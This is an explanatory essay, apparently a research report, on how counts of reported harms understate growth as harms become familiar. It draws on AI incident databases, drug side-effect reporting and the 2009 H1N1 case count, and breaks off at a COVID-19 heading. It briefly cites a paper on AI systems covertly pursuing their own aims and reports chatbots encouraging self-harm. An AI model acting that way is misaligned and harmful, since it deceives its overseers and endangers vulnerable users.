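# When familiar AI harms stop being reported as they become common

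## What a count of reports can and cannot show

In May 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan said he faced "an unprecedented circumstance": a brief against the airline Avianca cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented (The Irish Times, *I apologize for the confusion earlier*, 2023). Newsrooms in several countries ran the story, and the AI Incident Database's entry for that one case, *Incident 541*, holds 58 reports. In spring 2026, *The Mistake Will Not Recur*, a post on the legal blog Lowering the Bar, described a lawyer's reliance on AI output as, by itself, "no longer sufficiently newsworthy".

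Such filings had not become rare. The Paris-based researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the list held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, some 90% of them from that year. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 by 17 May 2026, and the company Vaquill found 2,184 there in October. One blogger's boredom proves little by itself, but it illustrates a general difficulty with records of harm.

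Most public knowledge of AI harm comes from records that depend on somebody choosing to report. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive that human editors build mostly from news articles that contributors submit. The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) automatically finds harms and potential harms in world news. People use these records to identify trends. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which sorts AIID entries by type of risk, the 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have both used its results to describe how incidents are changing. If victims, editors and regulators report a harm less often once it is common, the number of recorded incidents can stay level while the harm grows. It takes evidence to establish whether reporting drops in this way and by how much, but the effect of a given drop on a recorded trend can be calculated.

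### Reports, events and the reporting rate

The report count, R, is the number of events that reach a given record, such as a database, a regulator's file or the news. Let N be the number of true events in the same period. The reporting rate, p, is the share of those events that end up in the record. Then

R = N × p.

Prevalence is how common a harm is in a population or in the use of a system. N is the number of new events per period, a closely related measure that epidemiologists call incidence.

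N itself depends on exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, users or conversations. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes exposure, harm per unit of exposure, and people's propensity to notice and report harm. In their main case, they estimate that conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of harmful conversations therefore grew by a factor of 1.7, while the share that were harmful fell by nearly half. The figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's data on ChatGPT to every other chatbot, but they show how total harm can rise even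 as each use becomes safer.

Some industries have estimates of the share of incidents that get reported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Such an estimate requires a measure of incidents that does not depend on anyone choosing to report them. Nobody has such a measure for most AI harms, and Mengesha and colleagues give no rate, saying that news-based databases capture "only a fraction" of the total.

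A count of reports can show the trend in a harm even when the reporting rate is low, provided that rate stays constant. The number of reports R is the number of events N times the reporting rate p, so ln R = ln N + ln p, and the growth rate of reports equals the growth rate of events plus the growth rate of the reporting rate. (This is exact for continuous growth and close for small yearly percentages.) If p stays at 2% for a decade, reports grow exactly as fast as events. If events grow by 8% a year while p shrinks by 8% a year, the number of reports stays roughly level.

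A count of reports can understate how much a harm has grown if the reporting rate falls. For example, if events increase tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000, while the reporting rate falls from 5% to 1%, reports only double, from 50 to 100.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than levels because stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods with the same method. This holds for a database that always misses non-English news to the same degree, but not for a familiarity effect, which is a fall in the reporting rate that happens because the harm has become common or well known, since that bias changes along with the quantity the analyst wants to measure.

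### When the reporting rate falls as events rise

A simple way to write down a familiarity effect is to let the reporting rate fall as a power of the number of events:

p = c × N^(−a), and therefore R = c × N^(1−a).

Here c is a constant, and the parameter a measures how strongly reporting fades. When a = 0, familiarity has no effect. In the table, the number of events grows tenfold from 1,000. The starting reporting rate is 5%, which gives 50 reports.

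| a | Reporting rate at 10,000 events | Reports | Recorded trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 500 | Matches the true growth |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 158 | Growth understated |
| 0.7 | 1% | 100 | Growth understated |
| 1 | 0.5% | 50 | Flat |
| 1.3 | 0.25% | 25 | Falling |

In the worked example, a is about 0.7. At that value, each doubling of events cuts the reporting rate by 38%, so the number of reports rises by only 23%. Reports still increase when events do, but they understate how fast events are increasing.

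When a = 1, the record carries no information about growth. A newsletter that runs one item a week on a topic, whatever happens that week, produces this kind of record. When a is above 1, the number of reports falls as the harm grows. Gradual boredom probably wouldn't reduce reporting that much. A more likely cause is an abrupt change, such as a rule that excludes a whole category of event or an outlet that stops covering a subject.

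The formula is a convenient approximation. It cannot hold for very small numbers, because with the constants of the worked example the reporting rate would exceed 100% below about 14 events. Familiarity may also depend on publicity or on all events so far, rather than on this year's events. The exponent a is useful because it makes the size of the problem explicit. A doubling of reports could mean that events doubled, if a is 0, or that they rose tenfold, if a is 0.7, and reports alone cannot show which.

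### How an AI harm gets into a database

The AIID depends on volunteers. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors work passively, sending in articles they read about incidents. Editors then apply the five-question test in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence.

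The harm must also be more than "ordinary friction". A chatbot's wrong answer that no one relies on normally doesn't count, and neither does a service outage without serious consequences, even if thousands of users complain. Studies that find a pattern without identifying individual cases go into a separate class of "issues".

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026, ending at 1618. By mid-November, the database's home page showed number 1828, so the pace had risen from about 49 a month to about 60. The increase may reflect more harm, contributors reading more news, or editors working through a backlog. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating the archive as a census, and against using its counts as safety rates without dividing by a measure of exposure.

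AIM screens news reports with software rather than volunteers. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) or unrelated. The system then repeats this process on the individual articles. Finally, it compares each new event with the ten most similar summaries already in AIM, and a language model decides whether to merge them. The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards this produces each day, around 10 and around 30.

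The pipeline gathers articles on an event for only four days, so later coverage, such as reports of a lawsuit, is likely to enter as a separate event. Entries can far outnumber individual cases. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries in AIM that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm in the United States, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. The OECD also replaced its older classification software with language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier entries since. Such a change can alter the reporting rate even if the harms themselves have not changed.

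Both databases stand at the end of a longer path. In an appendix, Mengesha and colleagues describe it as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and someone can detect it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
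6. Scope: the report fits the database's definitions.

Invented court citations can go uncounted at several stages of the funnel. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) relays Charlotin's tally for a single day and gives three reasons why it is too low. Many invented citations go unnoticed (detection). Judges leave many of those they notice out of their decisions (recording). And most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings do not appear on the large legal databases where Charlotin could easily find them (capture).

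The reporting rate is the product of the passing rates at the six filters. If 60% of events pass each filter, about 5% reach the database. If that share falls to 46% at each filter, about 1% do. The fivefold drop in the worked example can therefore happen without a dramatic change in behaviour at any one filter.

It is fairly predictable which harms enter incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues list acute, dramatic, novel and plainly AI-related events with vocal, English-speaking victims as the most likely to be included, and slow, diffuse harms as the least likely. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that covertly pursue their own aims, likewise predicts that news-based databases will favour incidents that are novel, emotive or deadly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, adds that dependency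 and subtle persuasion rarely produce a discrete event to report. Slow harms are underreported from the start, so a count understates how common they are. Other harms can become less likely to be reported over time, because they lose their novelty as they recur.

### Four routes to a familiarity effect

Victims and witnesses may stop reporting a harm as it becomes familiar. People who find an invented fact in a chatbot's answer for the first time may complain, post about it or call a journalist, but once they know that chatbots make things up, they may correct the error and carry on. If nobody discloses the error, editors never get to decide whether to cover it.

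Editors may stop covering the harm even though people still bring it to them. The blog Lowering the Bar kept covering the subject, but its writer now wanted "some distinguishing characteristic", and found one in a case where the Supreme Court of Alabama had dismissed the clients' whole appeal over their lawyer's filings. The blog's reporting threshold had risen. A reporting threshold is how severe or novel an event must be before a rule, editor or database will record it. As the threshold rises, the reported cases become more extreme on average, so a reader could conclude that the harm is becoming rarer and more severe when it is becoming more common and its severity has not changed.

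A regulator may stop requiring reports of a fault it considers well understood, or ask for summaries instead of individual cases. Of the reasons reports might stop, this is the easiest to detect, because the rule change is public and dated. So far, though, there are few requirements to report everyday AI harms that a regulator could withdraw. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents", but Mengesha and colleagues argue that this term leaves out many harms most people would call serious. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of frontier developers and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control.

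Databases may merge similar events into one entry, and they have more to merge once a type of event is common. AIM's similarity check can do this, and AIID editors can treat a coordinated campaign as a single incident. One AIID entry from November 2026 covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to deceive more than 20,000 victims. The scam adds only one to a count of entries, even though the archive holds the information and nobody has lost interest.

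### Four things that look like a familiarity effect

Reports about a product may fall because the product is ageing. As people move to a newer system, they use the old one less, so there are fewer harmful events to report. Users and journalists may also pay most attention to a product in its first year, whether its faults are common or rare. Comparing an old product with a new one that has the same fault would help distinguish these explanations from familiarity with the harm. If familiarity is the cause, the new product should get few reports from the outset.

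The reporting rate may have fallen because cases became milder on average. Suppose that a newspaper covers half of all severe cases and no mild ones. In the first year there are 1,000 events, 100 of them severe, and the newspaper covers 50. Later there are 10,000 events, 200 of them severe, and it covers 100. The reporting rate falls from 5% to 1%, with the same numbers as in the worked example, even though the newspaper's threshold has not changed and nobody has grown used to the harm. Distinguishing this from a familiarity effect requires comparing reporting rates for cases of similar severity.

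A count may stay flat because an agency or archive has run out of capacity. Staff who can process 50 cases a month will process 50 even if more arrive, which produces the flat line of a = 1. Atherton and McGregor say the AIID's coverage depends partly on editor capacity. Unlike a loss of interest in familiar harms, overload also affects new harms handled by the same staff, and more staff would fix it. A backlog can also make the latest months of any chart dip because their entries have not arrived yet. *Scheming in the wild* notes that reports can take days, weeks or even months to enter a database.

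Finally, coverage of a harm can fall as a share of news while it rises in number. According to the header of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in September 2026, incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had "gone down as a share of all AI news". If incident stories go from 100 of 1,000 AI stories to 200 of 4,000, their number doubles but their share halves. Neither figure is a reporting rate, because neither is divided by the number of harms.

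### Publicity pushes the other way

A warning, a lawsuit or a burst of publicity can raise the reporting rate, an effect called stimulated reporting. It often results from the same events that make a harm familiar. Opposing lawyers now know to look for invented citations, and Charlotin has built an automated checker that finds them. A well-known harm can therefore be more likely to pass the detection filter but less likely to pass the filters that depend on an editor's interest.

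The chatbot and self-harm case may be an example. Matching incidents in the AIID rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while harmful conversations rose an estimated 1.7-fold. The two series measure different things, and of the 12 incidents, three were safety tests and three were composite accounts. Still, such deaths were prominent in the news in these years and led to wrongful-death lawsuits, so a higher reporting rate is at least as plausible an explanation as a sudden worsening of the harm.

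*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes two opposing effects on the number of reports in the AIID. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage. The paper says these effects partly offset each other and underreporting probably "heavily dominates", but this is a suspicion, not a measurement.

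The reporting rate can also change from year to year. Suppose that events double each year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. A lawsuit in the second year raises the reporting rate from 2% to 5%, then interest fades and the rate falls to 1.5% in the third. The number of reports would go from 20 to 100 to 60. On a chart, the problem would appear to have peaked in the second year, even though events doubled again in the third.

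## Drug side effects: do doctors stop reporting what they already know?

Drug regulators have collected reports of side effects for decades, and researchers have long suspected that doctors report a side effect less often once it is well known. Regulators need these reports because trials before approval are small and short, and often exclude children, the elderly and people with other illnesses, so some side effects appear only after a drug goes on sale. Doctors, pharmacists and patients then choose whether to report what they see, either to the regulator or to the manufacturer, which must pass reports on. Pharmacologists call this spontaneous reporting.

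The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps such reports in its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Lakhan (2026) analysed more than 32 million of them in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the equivalent Yellow Card scheme.

Unlike most AI harms, drug side effects can be measured independently of reports. Researchers can monitor all the patients on a ward, or question every doctor who prescribed a drug, and then check how many of the reactions reached the regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

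Most serious reactions also went unreported. In general practice, median under-reporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% even for serious reactions. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national reporting programme. Such studies show that the reporting rate is low, but each measures it only once and in a different place, so they cannot show whether it falls as a reaction becomes familiar.

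### The Weber effect

In 1984, J. C. P. Weber described reports of side effects from seven anti-inflammatory drugs in the UK. Reports rose until about the end of a drug's second year on the market and then declined. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014) write in *The Weber Effect* that Weber attributed the decline to fewer reports of "clinically mild or trivial reactions". Reports of serious problems, such as perforated ulcers and blood disorders, stayed fairly constant.

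Later authors often left out that qualification and treated the "Weber effect" as a general law that side-effect reports for any drug peak after two years and then drop quickly. The UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines attached a milder caution to its data, saying that reporting tends to be highest in a medicine's first one or two years and then falls.

A decline in reports means a lower reporting rate only if doctors keep prescribing the drug as much as before. Even then, the decline may have causes other than loss of interest. Hoffman and colleagues point out that UK guidelines at the time told prescribers to pay special attention to side effects during a drug's first two years. Reports in Weber's data peaked just as that period ended, so doctors may have reported less partly because the instruction no longer applied.

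Attempts to replicate the effect had mixed results. Hoffman and colleagues cite one successful replication with anti-inflammatory drugs in US data, a partial one with antidepressants, and a study in which only some anti-inflammatory drugs followed the pattern. Their own, much larger test covered 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010, each with at least 1,000 reports naming it as the main suspect. They counted 334,984 reports by quarter for up to four years after approval.

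Reports typically rose for about three quarters and then stayed roughly level for the next 13. For the 42 drugs with enough data, the researchers fitted a straight line to the counts from the eighth quarter to the sixteenth. Six drugs showed a significant decline, 14 a significant rise and 22 no significant trend. The Weber effect does not hold as a general rule about report counts in modern US data.

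The Weber effect still appears for individual drugs. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a study of three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy in the EU, found that reports for nusinersen peaked at the end of its second year and then fell by about 16% a year, but the other two drugs did not follow this pattern. Some authors also use the term very loosely. *Computational pharmacovigilance of tranexamic acid* describes a "typical Weber effect" even though its series begins in 2004 and does not peak until 2019.

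### A level count can hide a falling rate

Hoffman and colleagues had no data on how many people took each drug, so they could analyse only report counts. A successful drug usually gains patients for years after launch. If the number of patients doubled while reports stayed level, and the risk to each patient did not change, the share of side effects that were reported must have halved. The plateau therefore counts against the Weber effect but is compatible with a strong familiarity effect.

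The researchers saw no obvious reason why under-reporting would affect their analysis of trends. That holds only if the degree of under-reporting stays constant, and whether it does is the question here. Their requirement of 1,000 reports may also have excluded drugs whose reports declined early. AdverseEvents, Inc., which funded the study and employed most of the researchers, had an interest in the result because it had built a platform for analysing FAERS data.

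In *Identifying patterns of adverse event reporting*, McAdams, Governale and colleagues (2008) studied four blood-pressure drugs of the same class, losartan, valsartan, irbesartan and candesartan. To account for use, they divided the number of reports by the number of US prescriptions. The raw counts followed no clear pattern, but serious reports per prescription were highest in the first year and fell continually for all four drugs, and so did reports that patients and health workers sent directly to the FDA.

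McAdams and colleagues concluded that these drugs did not show the Weber effect because reports did not peak at two years, and Hoffman and colleagues cite the study as evidence against the effect. But for anyone using reports to measure a trend, a rate that falls from the first year is at least as much of a problem as one that falls from the third. The decline in serious reports is also hard to reconcile with the idea that only trivial reactions stop being reported.

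A reporting rate is the number of reports divided by the number of reactions, so reports per prescription still don't measure it. Many side effects appear soon after a patient starts a drug. Patients who react badly tend to stop taking it, while those who tolerate it may renew their prescriptions for years. As a drug ages, a larger share of its prescriptions therefore goes to people already known to tolerate it. Reactions per prescription can then fall, and reports per prescription with them, even if doctors report the same share of reactions as before.

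### Known reactions compared with new ones

A more direct test compares known and unknown reactions to the same drugs at the same time. *Underreporting of suspected adverse drug reactions to newly marketed (“black triangle”) drugs* (Martin, Kapoor and colleagues, 1998) made this comparison for ten new drugs in English general practice. A research unit had identified patients through dispensing records and sent their doctors questionnaires asking which reactions they suspected and whether they had reported them to the regulator. The doctors listed 3,045 suspected reactions and said they had reported 275 of them, or 9%.

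The researchers then checked whether each reaction already appeared in the drug's official product information, in which case they called it "labelled".

| Type of reaction | Suspected by doctors | Reported to regulator | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, unlabelled | 81 | 26 | 32.1% |
| Serious, labelled | 64 | 7 | 10.9% |
| Not serious, labelled | 1,443 | 94 | 6.5% |

Doctors were about three times as likely to report a serious reaction if it was not on the label. The numbers are small, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 6. Doctors also reported non-serious reactions significantly more often if they were not on the label. If a reaction was on the label, its seriousness made only a slight difference to how often doctors reported it.

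This gap seems to come from the doctors' own preference for reporting unfamiliar reactions, rather than from official rules. All ten drugs were new, and the regulator wanted reports of every suspected reaction to them, however minor, although many of the doctors probably did not know this.

People who report side effects give the same explanation themselves. In *What are the patients' and health care professionals' understanding and behaviors*, Januskiene, Segec and colleagues (2020) analysed a European Medicines Agency survey of 2,918 patients, health workers and members of the public. The most common reason for not reporting a reaction was that it was already known (35%), followed by its not being serious (18%) and doubt about whether the medicine had caused it (15%). The respondents were unusually likely to report, as about three-quarters of those who had seen or experienced a reaction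 said they had reported at least one. People who never report may have other reasons, such as not knowing that they can.

### Rules that favour the unexpected

Reporting rules also give priority to new reactions. In the United States, a manufacturer must report a reaction to the FDA within 15 days of learning about it if it is both serious and "unexpected", meaning that the drug's current label does not list it. A reaction also counts as unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than the label suggests. If a label mentions only raised liver enzymes, for example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected. Other reactions go into periodic reports, which are due every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that.

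Once the FDA adds a reaction to a drug's label, new cases no longer go into the fast 15-day reports. The number of 15-day reports could therefore drop suddenly even if patients were having the reaction as often as before. The FDA still receives individual reports of these cases later. For medical devices, it has at times accepted summaries instead.

In the UK, which side effects doctors are asked to report depends on how new the medicine is. New medicines under additional monitoring carry an inverted black triangle, and the MHRA's *Suspect an adverse reaction* asks for reports of all suspected reactions to them, serious or not. For established medicines, the official guidance, *The Yellow Card scheme*, asks for reports of all serious reactions, "even if the effect is well recognised". Mild reactions are therefore less likely to be recorded once a medicine loses its triangle, but under the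 guidance doctors should still report serious ones.

Many health workers don't follow these distinctions. In *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals*, Thorne, Bruggink and colleagues (2018) surveyed 125 cancer doctors, pharmacists and nurses. They found that 54% said a black triangle did not change what they reported, and only 38% knew which reactions to report after the triangle was removed. The UK rule probably affects the record less than its wording suggests.

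In Japan, company representatives visit health workers every two to four weeks during a drug's first six months on sale, according to *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*. An early peak in reports could therefore reflect how hard companies look for side effects at launch.

Prioritizing reports of new reactions makes sense if the aim is to discover hazards. A few reports of liver failure may reveal a danger that the trials missed, while another thousand reports of a headache already on the label add little and take up staff time. But regulators also use reports of known reactions. The MHRA studies well-known side effects to find out which patients are most at risk and monitors how often the effects occur, according to its *What to include in your Yellow Card of an adverse drug reaction*.

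Doctors' preference for reporting unlabelled reactions also makes trends hard to measure. Suppose a serious reaction affects 1,000 patients a year while it is unlabelled, and doctors report it at the rate Martin and colleagues found, 32.1%. The regulator receives 321 reports. The reaction then goes on the label, the reporting rate drops to 10.9%, and growing use of the drug raises the number of cases to 3,000. The regulator now receives 327 reports, almost the same number as before, although cases have tripled.

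Rule changes can also create an apparent increase. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes much of the growth in the EU's database to consumer reports of non-serious reactions, following legal changes in 2012 that took full effect in late 2017. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*, a study of German reports on medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, links a rise in reports between 2017 and 2018 to the same changes. It suggests that reports may have fallen between 2021 and 2022 because people gave priority to reports about COVID-19 vaccines.

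### Do safety warnings bring in more reports?

Several studies of individual drugs have found stimulated reporting, a rise in side-effect reports after a warning or publicity. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014), the largest test of this effect so far, lists some of them. FDA researchers saw a large increase in reports of muscle breakdown from statins, which lower cholesterol, after an alert about one statin, cerivastatin. In Italy, three of four regulatory warnings led to more reports. An Australian study found a similar effect after media publicity linked a sleeping pill to amnesia and sleepwalking-type behaviour.

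Researchers may have chosen these drugs because they had attracted attention, so Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues looked at 100 drugs with FDA alerts. They could compare the change in reports after the real alert with the change after a "sham alert", an arbitrary date five quarters earlier, for 43 of the drugs. Over two quarters, all reports rose by a median of 1% after real alerts and 9% after sham ones. Over four quarters, the rises were 5% and 30%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

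More surprisingly, across 61 pairs of a drug and a reaction named in an alert, the median number of reports of that reaction fell by 4.8% in the four quarters after a real alert but rose by 59.3% after a sham one. This could look like a familiarity effect, with doctors losing interest once the FDA had confirmed the danger.

The choice of sham date offers a simpler explanation. The four quarters after the sham alert are the four quarters just before the real one, when the reports that prompted the FDA to act may have been piling up. An increase then is to be expected. After the warning, doctors may also have prescribed the drug less or avoided giving it to high-risk patients, which would reduce the number of reactions. Without data on use, the study cannot separate these effects from a change in reporting.

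Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues show that an FDA alert doesn't automatically produce a surge of reports. They list the exceptions in a supplement. Most involved the heart or blood vessels, while others concerned suicidality and hostility. There is therefore no standard correction for a jump in reports after a warning, and an analyst who sees one needs to check that particular case.

### Familiarity, drug age and changing use

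No study here followed one reaction over time while measuring how often it occurred, how many people took the drug and how many cases doctors reported, so we cannot say what percentage of a typical decline in reports comes from familiarity. The studies do provide evidence about each possible cause.

Martin and colleagues provide the best evidence that familiarity reduces reporting. They compared known and unknown reactions to the same new drugs, so a drug's age or a change in its use is unlikely to explain the threefold gap. But they counted only reactions that a doctor had already recognised as possible side effects, and doctors are probably better at recognising reactions listed on the label. Suppose doctors recognised 90% of serious labelled reactions but only 30% of unlabelled ones. This would cancel out the threefold gap among recognised reactions, and doctors would report about 10%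 of all serious reactions in both groups.

The blood-pressure drugs suggest that a drug's time on the market affects reporting separately from doctors' familiarity with its side effects. These drugs belong to one class and reached the US market one after another between 1995 and 1998, so doctors prescribing the later ones could already know much about their likely side effects. Yet serious reports per prescription were highest in each drug's own first year. Familiarity with the class alone would not produce that pattern, but extra attention to new products could, as could the growing share of prescriptions that go to patients who tolerate the drug.

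Reports about a drug can fall because fewer patients take it, even if each side effect is as likely to be reported as before. *Diverging Safety Signals* lists patients switching to another drug as one possible reason for the fall in reports about nusinersen. Rising use can also hide a drop in the share of side effects that get reported, as it may have for some of the 62 drugs in FAERS.

If the threefold gap in reporting applied to all cases of a serious reaction, and the reaction became ten times as common as it went from unknown to known, reports would rise about 3.4-fold. A drop of that size in the reporting rate could offset a tripling of harm, but keeping reports from rising during a tenfold increase would require the rate to fall further after the reaction was known. None of these studies measured whether that happens.

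## Infectious diseases: when health agencies stop counting every case

Health agencies sometimes stop counting cases of a disease on purpose, and they publish their reasons. For some diseases, surveys also measure infections directly, so researchers can track what share of infections is reported as the disease spreads. This was not possible in the studies of drug side effects.

### The end of the 2009 flu count

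In April 2009, a new strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in the United States. By 6 July, countries had reported 94,512 laboratory-confirmed cases and 429 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO), which published regular tables of the totals. Ten days later, WHO said it would stop issuing the tables, and countries where the virus was spreading widely no longer had to report individual cases.

WHO's *Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 briefing note 3 (revised)* (2009) explains why health agencies stop counting every case. Further spread was inevitable, and the number of cases made laboratory confirmation "extremely difficult, if not impossible". In some countries, trying to confirm every case was using most of the national laboratory capacity, which left little for investigating severe cases. WHO also thought that heavily affected countries no longer needed counts of individual cases to judge the risk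 or choose a response. Most patients recovered within a week, even without treatment.

A week after the announcement, WHO's *Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 briefing note 4* (2009) reported that cases were still increasing substantially in many countries, including some that had been affected for a while.

A country's reporting requirements now depended on how common the virus was there. Newly affected countries still reported their first confirmed cases and, where feasible, weekly totals. Countries with widespread transmission switched to the indicators they already used for seasonal flu. WHO recommended that they test at least ten samples a week to confirm that the pandemic virus was causing the illness and to watch for changes in the virus. All countries were to look out for unusual events, such as clusters of deaths or a surge in emergency visits. In effect, WHO had raised its reporting threshold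 from any confirmed infection to a country's first infections and unusual events.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its last count of individual cases on 24 July, with 43,771 cases and 302 deaths (CDC, 2009). Its reasons for stopping, given in *H1N1 Monitoring Questions & Answers*, were similar to WHO's. Doctors tested so few patients that the benefit of the count was "questionable", and counting had become very expensive for the states. CDC relied instead on its seasonal flu systems, which track the share of doctor visits for flu-like symptoms, the share of samples that test positive, hospital admissions and deaths.

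The count had also misled people. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, complained in CIDRAP News' *WHO suspends reporting of H1N1 case counts* (2009) that almost everyone treated confirmed cases as the total. This made the pandemic look both smaller and deadlier than it was, because people divided deaths by confirmed cases. CDC's last figures give a death rate of 0.7% by that method.

### The cost and value of one more case

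Confirming a case takes a swab, a laboratory test and some paperwork, whether it is a country's first case or its hundred-thousandth, so the total cost grows with the epidemic. Meanwhile, each report becomes less useful to the agency. A first case shows that the virus has arrived, but one more mild case among thousands is unlikely to change any decision.

An agency can also track the trend from a sample. A sample's precision depends mainly on its size, not on the size of the epidemic. If a laboratory tests a random 1,000 patients with flu-like symptoms and 30% have the virus, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, whether ten thousand or ten million people are ill. In WHO's *Transcript of virtual press conference with Dr Keiji Fukuda* (2009), a reporter asked how countries would tell pandemic flu from seasonal flu, and Fukuda, a senior WHO official, replied that they could do so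 without testing everybody. WHO's minimum of ten samples a week would be too few to measure a trend, though, because the margin of error would be about 28 points.

WHO and CDC cited both overload and the falling value of reports when they stopped counting every H1N1 case, so the count ended partly because capacity was limited and partly because cases had become familiar. Unlike an editor who loses interest in a story, the agencies announced the change, gave its date and said what would replace the count.

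### Estimating all cases from confirmed ones

Soon after the count ended, Reed, Angulo and colleagues (2009), in *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009*, estimated how many people had fallen ill. They divided the number of confirmed cases by the chance that a case would get through every stage needed to be reported to CDC. They used separate figures for hospital patients, who were more likely to be tested.

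| Stage | Patients outside hospital | Hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patient seeks medical care | 42–58% | 100% |
| Doctor takes a specimen | 19–34% | 40–75% |
| Specimen goes for confirmatory testing | 20–30% up to 12 May, then 5–15% | 50–90% |
| Test detects the virus | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Confirmed case reaches CDC | 95–100% | 95–100% |

The ranges for the first stages came from surveys in up to ten states and from investigations of outbreaks in Chicago and at a university in Delaware. The estimate of the test's accuracy came from published studies, and the last row was an assumption.

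At the midpoints of the ranges, a patient outside hospital before 12 May had about a 3.1% chance of passing all five stages (0.50 × 0.265 × 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.975), so each confirmed case represented about 33 real ones. After 12 May, the third figure fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which lowered the overall chance to 1.2%, and each confirmed case represented about 81.

Reed and colleagues did not rely on midpoints. A computer drew a random value from each range, calculated the result and repeated this 10,000 times. The median multiplier was 33 for the earlier period, 84 for the later one and 2.7 for hospital patients. Applied to the confirmed cases, these give:

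- 4,759 cases outside hospital up to 12 May × 33 ≈ 157,000
- 33,909 cases outside hospital after 12 May × 84 ≈ 2,850,000
- 5,009 hospital patients × 2.7 ≈ 14,000

The total is about 3.0 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 5.7 million. Reed and colleagues also roughly estimated 800 deaths, assuming that CDC missed the same share of deaths as of hospital patients. That implies a death rate of about 0.03%, far below the 0.7% among confirmed cases.

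The multiplier changed in May because officials, facing rising cases and strained laboratories, told doctors to concentrate confirmatory tests on hospital patients. Among people who were not hospitalized, CDC recorded seven times as many cases after 12 May as before it, but the estimated number of real cases was 18 times as high. Comparing only the recorded cases would have greatly underestimated the growth.

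However, the researchers assumed the fall in the reporting rate rather than estimating it with the model. They had a measured value for the share of specimens sent for testing, 26%, but only for the period up to 3 May. For the later period they chose a lower range because the guidance had changed. If people gradually stop reporting a harm and nobody measures the decline, the multiplier method will keep using the old rate and give the wrong trend. Applying multipliers to AI incidents would raise the same problem.

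The figures may not apply to other places either. *Estimates of the True Number of Cases of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009*, a study of Beijing, started with the number of patients with flu-like illness at the city's larger hospitals, rather than with confirmed cases, and multiplied it by the share of such patients who tested positive. Agencies continued to collect this kind of data after they stopped counting cases.

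Blood tests can detect past infections even in people who never saw a doctor about them. Reed, Katz and colleagues (2012), in *Prevalence of Seropositivity to Pandemic Influenza A/H1N1 Virus in the United States*, tested 2,759 specimens that patients had given for routine screening. After adjusting for age, they found that 36.9% of people had antibodies to the virus by the end of 2009. Some had antibodies from vaccination or earlier flu strains, so the share infected was lower. The survey also covers the large autumn wave, so it cannot confirm the estimate of 3 million for the spring and early summer.

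### COVID-19: the reporting rate rose, then fell

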